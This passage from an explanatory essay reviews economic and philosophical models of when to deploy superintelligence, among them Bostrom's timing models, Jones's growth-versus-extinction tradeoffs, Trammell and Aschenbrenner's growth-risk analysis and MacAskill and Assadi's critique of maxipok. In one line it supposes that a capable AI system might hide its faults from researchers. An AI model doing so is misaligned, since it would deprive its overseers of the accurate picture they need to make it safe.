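Bostrom's more surprising result concerns Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year until then. If developers could choose, they would serve existing people best by getting AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years before deploying it. They would then launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been ready. This is because time spent with the finished system lowers the risk faster than time spent preparing for it. Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI and then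 being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

The advice works only if developers slow down at the end, and Bostrom doubts that anyone can count on that. The frontrunner might use its lead over competitors for extra safety work, but he thinks it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That could cover the pause that suits existing people, but not the six years that maxipok favors. If developers rush through Phase 1 and competition then prevents Phase 2, they will have hurried without gaining the safety that was supposed to justify it.

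The burst of progress is also an assumption. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate a pattern, and researchers might find that a capable system hides its faults or that nobody understands it well enough to repair it. He addresses part of this uncertainty in another model, where nobody knows the starting risk but developers learn about it from periodic safety tests. They then need a policy for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In four of his eight scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let developers launch sooner.

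A badly designed pause could do harm. Bostrom mentions many dangers, including that it might come too early, push research into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively afterwards. He stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who gets to decide?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a complete ban. He also doubts that people want what the models assume. He expects that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

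Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a patient decides whether to have an operation, but in Bostrom's version a social planner decides for everyone. Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away from them, and that the same is true of AI. He added that the real outcome will probably depend on processes that are far from ideal, so it helps to know which direction to push in.

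His reply defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't establish that anyone may act on the result. This gap is serious because age groups differ in what they stand to gain or lose. At a risk of 30%, the 80-year-old in the earlier example would gain from an immediate launch and the 20-year-old would lose. A company that launched then would impose the risk on the young for the benefit of the old, whatever the average effect on humanity.

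Häggström also suspects that the limits Bostrom places on his analysis work as a "deniability clause". Readers will take away a case for speed, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one point of view. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a case for speed, and Bostrom conceded in reply that this was plausible. The criticism is about his presentation, not his calculations, but some of his sentences do invite it. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we count existing people alone.

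### Does humanity's survival matter to existing people?

Unlike a failed operation, a failed superintelligence might kill everyone. Several commenters thought that existing people care about this difference because they want their children to have lives of their own and humanity to continue after they are gone. One argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's models, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably wiped us out.

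Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had considered concern for relatives in the paper and thought it might roughly cancel out, since people who want a later date for their grandchildren's sake also have parents and grandparents who would benefit from an earlier one. He wrote that the desire for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk he had "(lamely)" put off. He also thought governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally.

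The evidence on how much people care about distant generations is mixed. Another commenter cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked most directly, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Critics replied that people can care less about future generations than about present ones and still care a lot about whether humanity ends.

Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait 8 months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that lets them wait 11 years and still expect to live more than 1,000. The longer wait reduces the risk from almost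 19% to about 6%, and the years they give up are ones they would never have had without AI.

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Existing people should then be equally willing to accept a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. A commenter thought that almost everyone would find the second deal horrible. The 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, because the second deal leaves some survivors, who can have descendants.

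Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise average life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, and it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, and noted that the deal would leave some people with enormously long lives and others with none. The commenter replied that the more elaborate models have the same problem at lower levels of risk, since they often recommend launching when the risk is still substantial. Bostrom's distinctions are good reasons to reject a lottery that kills people, but also to doubt that adding up years of life can settle when to launch.

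Other readers thought Bostrom had given too little attention to ways of saving lives without superintelligence. He considers what would happen if ageing research succeeded but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Such a success could change the decision. If ordinary medicine doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the tolerance in the worked case would fall from 19% to 10%, which is the AI's present risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies at low temperatures so that future doctors might revive them, would make a longer wait better for existing people, but he doubted that either would soon help on a large scale.

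### What an extra year would have to achieve

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei instead called for a slower pace. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. The aim is to gain an extra year or two to make AI safe.

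Each entry in the table uses the waiting formula to give the smallest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would make up for the delay. The table assumes that the AI has a 10% risk without the delay, a figure chosen for comparison and not Amodei's estimate.

| What counts as lost | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of existing people | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Safety from a background risk of 1% a year | 0.9 | 1.8 |
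| Safety from a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| One year in a billion of the cosmic future | 0.00000009 | 0.00000018 |

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a one-year delay lowers a 10% risk to 9%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 8.1%. Someone who follows maxipok should accept either delay, because the reduction outweighs the background risk, easily if that risk is 0.1% a year and barely if it is 1%. On Bostrom's assumptions about longevity, either delay would leave existing people worse off.

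Existing people could still gain from an extra year if it came at the right time. On the schedule with a burst of progress, the first year after AGI was ready would lower the risk from 10% to 5.7%, almost twice the reduction needed to make the wait worthwhile for them. The second year would lower it by less than one more percentage point, so they should deploy before that year begins. A year of slower development before AGI exists would probably achieve less, and Bostrom advises hurrying at that stage. Followers of maxipok can accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, so they have reason to support slowing down at either stage.

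The table also assumes that the delay applies to whichever AI would otherwise cause the catastrophe. If Anthropic alone took an extra year, a competitor could deploy first, at the higher risk. Two of Amodei's three steps, coordination across the industry and between countries, therefore matter most for the calculation. Anthropic committed to the other step, outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else, but it cannot bring about coordination on its own.

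## What do economic models say about trading growth against extinction risk?

The losses from each year of waiting discussed so far have been of life, safety or energy. A successful AI could also make people much richer, and economists have tried to work out how much danger that gain would justify. The answer depends mainly on how much extra money helps people who already have plenty. Economists call well-being "utility" and the goods and services people use "consumption". They usually assume that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, which they call diminishing marginal utility.

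### When should a planner switch off a risky AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined a planner with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumed that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year.

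Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *T* the number of years. Consumption rises from 1 to *c* = exp(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability exp(−δ*T*). The planner chooses *T* to maximize the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of *c*. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth outweighs the extra chance of losing everything, and the two balance when

*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ

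where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

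How long *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ), or *u*(*c*) = *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1

Being dead has a utility of zero, and Jones sets the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. The number γ measures the curvature of the utility function. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility never rises above *ū*.

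The table shows the best choice at a risk of 1% a year. Jones calculated the results for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and those for the two rules follow from the same stopping condition.

| How utility depends on consumption | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (growth maximization) | No end | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| Logarithmically (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
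| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| Not at all (maxipok) | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

For a growth maximizer who values output for its own sake, a year of life is always worth exactly one year's consumption, so *v* never reaches 10. The expected size of the economy keeps growing by 9% a year while humanity's chance of survival falls towards zero. Growing the economy 20 trillionfold, roughly as far as the Sun's output would allow, would take about 300 years, and humanity would have less than a 5% chance of surviving that long. Accepting those odds is much like taking the double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy that Cowen refused.

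Consumption doesn't matter under maxipok, so someone who follows it accepts no risk for the sake of growth alone. Jones's planners fall between maxipok and growth maximization, and a larger γ moves them closer to maxipok.

Jones says his values for the yearly extinction risk are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 40 years to zero when that risk rises from 1% to 2%. His figures therefore can't be used to decide how long to run a real AI, but they show how much the best choice depends on the curvature of the utility function.

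### Why curvature decides the result

A simpler gamble makes the reason clearer. Suppose an AI offers one immediate jump in consumption, and consumption will otherwise stay where it is. The highest acceptable risk *p* is the one at which

(1 − *p*) × utility after the jump = utility today

Utility today is 6 in all three of Jones's cases. If consumption rises tenfold, logarithmic utility rises to 6 + ln 10 = 8.3, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 28%. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which rises only to 6.9, so the limit is 13%.

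| Consumption after the jump | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times today's | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | Any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, going from 55 times today's consumption to an infinite amount raises the acceptable risk by only a fifth of a percentage point. People already have six sevenths of all the utility they could ever get from consumption, so they would lose far more from extinction than they could gain from growth. Explosive growth justifies a large risk only if extra consumption keeps adding substantially to utility at levels no one has experienced. Most macroeconomists prefer values of γ above 1, but they estimate them from choices people make at ordinary incomes.

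Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption helps them more. With γ = 2 and an extinction risk of 2% a year, the average American should leave the AI off, but someone who consumes half as much should run it for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. A single decision about AI would therefore either expose richer people to a risk they don't want or leave poorer people in poverty they would take risks to escape.

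### What if AI also makes people live longer?

In Jones's second model, AI can also lower mortality. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Deploying the AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone, and the planner must deploy it now or never. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if the AI raises growth to 10% or brings infinite consumption immediately. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

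| | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of 7.1%, half the figure from the simple gamble, because people would keep getting richer without AI. Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk far more than any amount of consumption does. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the lives that extinction would end, so diminishing marginal utility doesn't reduce their value.

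His discounting explains the size of the effect. Mortality of 1% and a further discount of 1% together reduce the value of future well-being by 2% a year, so a constant benefit that lasts forever is worth 50 times its yearly value. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the total rate is 1.5% and the benefit is worth 67 times its yearly value. That improvement alone justifies a risk of about 25% (1 − 50/67).

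Jones then asked what happens if the planner discounts the future less, as a longtermist would. If the AI does not lower mortality, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does, in line with Bostrom's argument. But if the AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ = 3. In the example behind this result, the total discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future eleven times as valuable.

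The result depends on a population that can grow without limit. Jones holds the birth *rate* constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. He also tried a fixed *number* of births, in which case doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. In Bostrom's supercluster, however, resources limit how many people can live at once. If each person lived twice as long, there would be room for only half as many births, and the total years lived would stay the same. A total utilitarian who accepts that limit has no reason to risk extinction for longer lives.

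Medicine gives people alive today a stronger reason to deploy advanced AI, but they could also deploy it later, as in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. He also notes that his planner, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of people, and that anyone who considers extinction worse might accept less risk.

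### What would a pause or more safety spending achieve?

Tom Houlden added safety work to Jones's first model. In his extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), he first allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI. In the case where this change had the largest effect, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, because switching it off no longer ended all growth.

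He then considered a six-month pause before deploying an AI with 30% growth and a risk of 1% a year. He assumed that safety work during the pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised expected welfare by as much as 3.27%, but only when utility was weakly curved and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, it reduced welfare because people had to wait for the growth.

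A pause helps least when utility is strongly curved, because strong curvature makes planners more cautious. Cautious planners run the AI only briefly, so there is less risk for a pause to remove. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% raises the chance of survival by 2.7 percentage points if a planner runs the AI for 40 years, but by only 0.4 points if the planner runs it for 4.5 years.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of safety work, five years of work lower it from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years lower it to 0.27%. He originally found that pausing was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported that he had corrected a coding error and found worthwhile pauses that the original code had missed.

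In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people will develop AI and asked how much they should spend to make it safer. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If we count only people alive today, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades, depending on how effective the spending is.

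His model produces even higher figures. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases.

The baseline figure looks too high for his own assumptions. He supposes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, much less than the $85,000 cost. The model appears to compare the value of life in yearly terms with spending that lasts ten years. His general argument is stronger at higher risks. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%,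 depending on the question. At 5%, the same spending would avert deaths worth $125,000 per person, so a large programme would be worth its cost even if future generations counted for nothing.

### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

In Jones's models, life becomes more valuable as people get richer, provided γ is at least 1, so richer societies should be willing to give up more for safety. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) used this idea to argue that faster growth can reduce existential risk.

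*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Aschenbrenner's model, in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology. A larger economy is more dangerous if nothing else changes. But as people grow richer, they shift effort towards safety, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggests that we may now be in the middle of this "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes him as writing that the total probability of catastrophe depends on "the area under the risk curve". Faster growth makes the risk rise sooner but also fall sooner, which can make that area smaller.

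The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), begins by assuming no policy. The yearly risk depends only on the technology people have, which makes it a state risk in Binder's terms. If humanity spends 20 years at a risk of 0.1% a year and 50 years at 1%, and is safe after that, its chance of survival is about 59%. If all technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each stage and the chance rises to 77%. To someone living in the fifteenth year, the faster path looks reckless, because the yearly risk is already 1% instead of 0.1%.

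If technology stops advancing at a level that still carries some danger, the yearly chance of catastrophe never goes away and humanity eventually dies out. If no safe stage exists, the speed of technological progress doesn't affect the chance of long-term survival, because that chance is zero at any speed.

To explain why a safe stage might exist, Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce a planner who can give up consumption for safety. With *A* for the level of technology and *x* for the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the yearly risk is

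δ = constant × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the risk doubles. If people instead keep consumption the same and spend all the new capacity on safety, *x* halves, and the risk also halves because it is multiplied by 2 × ¼.

At first, the planner gives up no consumption, because people are so poor that consumption matters more than reducing risk. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the yearly risk begins to fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, which is also when utility has a ceiling in Jones's models. If γ is below 1, the planner always wants more consumption and lets the yearly risk settle above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

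Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. They choose the other inputs so that the risk is about 0.1% a year today and begins to decline in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 65%. A ten-year jump ahead in every technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In this model, people give up a growing share of possible consumption for safety. With the simulation's inputs, the share they still enjoy eventually halves about every 58 years, so consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%. Accelerationists can cite the model in favour of growth but not deregulation, since growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about Andreessen's manifesto.

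### When does speed make things worse?

The argument for speed assumes that safety advances along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while people speed up only the dangerous technology. This acceleration eliminates the chance of survival that humanity would otherwise have had. The laboratory creates a milder version of this problem if it deploys its AI immediately.

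The case for speed is also much weaker if the danger comes from introducing each new technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If humanity has to make ten inventions that each have a 1% chance of ending civilization, its chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. That is true of dangers that build up with time, but humanity would still have to take the same ten risky steps.

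Rushing can also make each step more dangerous, for example by leaving researchers no time to learn from one test before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the yearly risk proportional to the pace of invention raised to the power ζ. Without a policy response, the effect of faster progress depends on ζ:

- If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.
- If ζ is exactly 1, it makes no difference.
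- If ζ is above 1, it raises the total risk.

A good planner would respond to a faster pace with stricter safety measures. Once these are in place, brief accelerations raise total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This result assumes safety measures that protect against several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. If each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, the advantage is smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that other plausible models would probably be less favourable to speed.

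In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, this rate can be finite if crowding experiments together makes them more dangerous. But the article's claim that risk "is outrun" leaves out the possibility of growing too fast.

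Richer societies may also end up with less safety than the planner would choose. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Another commenter, on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested spending more on safety at the current rate of growth, which would lower the whole risk curve instead of moving society along it faster. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2020 that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields less.

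### Models of the AI laboratories themselves

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. In the model, each month with a dangerous system adds some risk, and so does each advance to a stronger one. If the laboratory slows down without using the extra time for safety research, the total risk rises, because it still makes the same advances but spends more months exposed to danger.

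Gan's example uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, going at full speed from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan asks whether a regulator could limit the monthly risk to about 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year.

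His solution is to do safety research first and then repeat the full-speed development path. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% at the lowest research productivity for which this plan can guarantee both limits. Under this plan, customers receive no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

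All these figures depend on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, no plan can fulfil both promises if the research is less than 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's estimates imply. The model also assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will protect against later, stronger ones. It represents rivals only as a deadline.

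*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) analyses competition between AI companies, which Gan leaves out. In its model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a threshold the companies are on. People are sometimes better off if companies merge or a cautious public developer joins the race.

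### What can a maxipok follower take from these models?

Someone who follows maxipok can ignore every limit Jones derives from the value of consumption, because higher living standards do not make an OK outcome more likely. They can also ignore the 25–30% limits that come from longer lives, unless longer lives would make civilization less likely to destroy itself. For them, Jones's spending estimates are a minimum, because he weighs safety against the consumption people give up, whereas they would keep spending as long as the money reduced existential risk.

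Followers of maxipok can accept Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result because it concerns the probability of survival. The planner in that model values consumption and may care little about the distant future, but someone who doesn't share the planner's aims can still use the model to predict what richer societies will do. If followers of maxipok accept the result, they would support balanced growth.

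In the simulation, holding all technology at today's level for ten years would lower humanity's chance of survival only slightly, from 65% to about 64.4%. If the AI's own danger is added to this, deploying now at a 5% risk leaves an overall chance of survival of about 61.8%, while waiting until the risk is 1% leaves about 63.7%. The laboratory should therefore wait, even if the delay stopped progress everywhere.

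## Is avoiding existential catastrophe the right thing to maximize?

The comparison between 63.7% and 61.8% counts only humanity's chance of survival. If all surviving futures are worth about the same, as maxipok assumes, that is enough to decide what the laboratory should do. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this assumption. They agree with Bostrom that the far future matters most and that preventing existential catastrophe is important. But they think people can also change how good a surviving future will be, and that this can matter as much as survival or more.

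### Splitting an action's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with a catastrophe worth zero. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the values under the baseline, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the values if someone takes the action. The gain in expected value is then

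(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part that comes from the change in *P* is the action's existential impact, and the part that comes from the change in *K* is its trajectory impact. Someone who follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

Bostrom's argument for safety over speed fits this formula. A ten-year delay is a trajectory impact that makes a billion-year future worse by one part in 100 million, while lowering the risk from 5% to 1% is an existential impact. He showed that the delay's impact is tiny, but other trajectory impacts could be far larger.

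MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with a case they call Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced biological weapons. If the world's governments unite into a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time.

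If the future under the present system has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04. Maxipok still favours it, because a future 5% worse than it could have been is not an existential catastrophe. In this case, any permanent loss of more than 1% would outweigh the added safety.

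### When would maxipok be right?

Maxipok would give the right answer here if such a loss were impossible. MacAskill and Assadi call one view Dichotomy. It holds that futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with some very high value, and that nothing we do can put the future outside them. If differences in value within each cluster are also small, we can make a large difference only by moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

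They then define maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the far future, any action that comes close to the best overall impact must come almost as close to the best existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight, because if one person gained permanent control of the world, the result could range from wonderful to horrifying, depending on what that person wanted. However, MacAskill and Assadi take three defences of Dichotomy seriously.

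### Do good societies converge?

Bostrom suggested one defence himself when he wrote that many sufficiently good civilizations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would keep improving until it had achieved perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that comes close enough.

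Convergence requires people to discover what is good and then act on it. The permanent dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear they would change his mind. Competition between cultures might push societies in the same direction, but a dictator with no rivals would not face that pressure, and people who understood it well enough might coordinate to resist it.

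A better argument for convergence comes from economics. People's desire for personal comforts weakens as they get richer, while their desire to do good may not. Someone who spends her first $10 million on herself and gives away the rest would give nothing from a fortune of $10 million, but 99.9% of a fortune of $10 billion. If future people are enormously rich, they could end up spending nearly all their resources on doing good, even if their desire to do so is weak.

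But MacAskill and Assadi point out that other desires might not weaken with wealth either. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and that competition could use up any amount of resources. Those who did want to do good might also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

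A great future may not require full agreement on values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that if such a future is hard to achieve, the most likely route is for some people to converge on good values and then trade or compromise with the rest. This would work only under the right conditions. The institutions that allow people to bargain could therefore affect the value of the future even if they didn't change the risk of extinction.

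### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Another defence of Dichotomy is that the value of the future has a ceiling, which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people with a flourishing natural world. Few people would give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that the utopia has a large share of the greatest possible value.

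A mathematical version adds up everyone's well-being and puts the total through a function that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent. A total of 3 units then gives 99.5% of the maximum value, and a total a million times larger adds only the remaining 0.5%.

This defence works only if the ceiling is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, futures that avoid catastrophe can still differ greatly in value. If it is so low that the present world has almost reached it, a vast future adds little value, which removes the original reason for caring so much about existential risk.

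A ceiling on value also makes the value of what we do depend on what happens elsewhere. If total value includes ancient societies and alien civilizations, we would have to know how well they fared to decide what to do now. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, anything we do changes the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small change, so someone who believed in the ceiling would act much like someone who didn't, except that they would care more about losses than gains.

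The most serious problem is that suffering doesn't seem to have a limit to match the one on value. A hell ten times as large as another seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that anyone who accepts a low ceiling on value but no floor should regard humanity's survival as bad on balance if such a hell has even a one in 10²² chance of happening. Such a person would favour extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

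### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence is that the best way to use matter and energy might create thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is what matters, valorium would be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that produced something else would be nearly worthless by comparison, even if its people were content.

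The value of the future depends on how good the likely uses of matter are, and people will choose many of those uses with some goal in mind. Almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value, but we can't infer from this that the likely ones have none. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't working cars either, yet General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

Evidence is mixed on how much better the best human experiences are than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the strength of a sensation usually rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus,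 and some research suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. Both findings could be right if experiences differ little within one area of life but enormously between areas. For example, holding a newborn child may be far better than eating ice cream, while holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years doubts that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known.

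This intuition is weak evidence, because nobody has had the experience in question. Humans evolved to feel terrible pain easily, since an injury can kill within minutes, but no comparable pressure favored equally intense joy. Minds designed differently might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about how much better the best uses are, but they deny that a large gap would be enough to establish Dichotomy.

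### A future with many owners

Their reason is that different groups could divide the universe's resources among themselves. Suppose valorium is a thousand times as valuable as anything else people would produce. If the groups that want to produce it control 1% of all resources, the future achieves about 1.1% of the possible value. If they control 2%, it achieves about 2.1%, and if they control half, just over 50%. Every value in between is possible. Raising their share from 1% to 2% would nearly double the value of the future without changing the chance of catastrophe.

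The same applies within groups, since individuals can divide their wealth between selfish and moral purposes. Even if value has an upper limit, Dichotomy does not follow, because some groups might use their share to cause suffering.

One forum commenter thought that division could support Dichotomy if there were enough groups, because differences between them would average out. If a million independent groups each had a 10% chance of using their resources well, the share of all resources used well would almost certainly be very close to 10%. The value of the future would then be predictable, but people could still change it. If better moral education or better institutions raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the future would be about a tenth more valuable.

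### Deciding without knowing

MacAskill and Assadi argue that a reasonable person should spread their confidence over several views, since nobody knows whether societies converge or whether value has a ceiling. If some of those views put most futures near the extremes and others put many in the middle, averaging them still leaves substantial probability in the middle.

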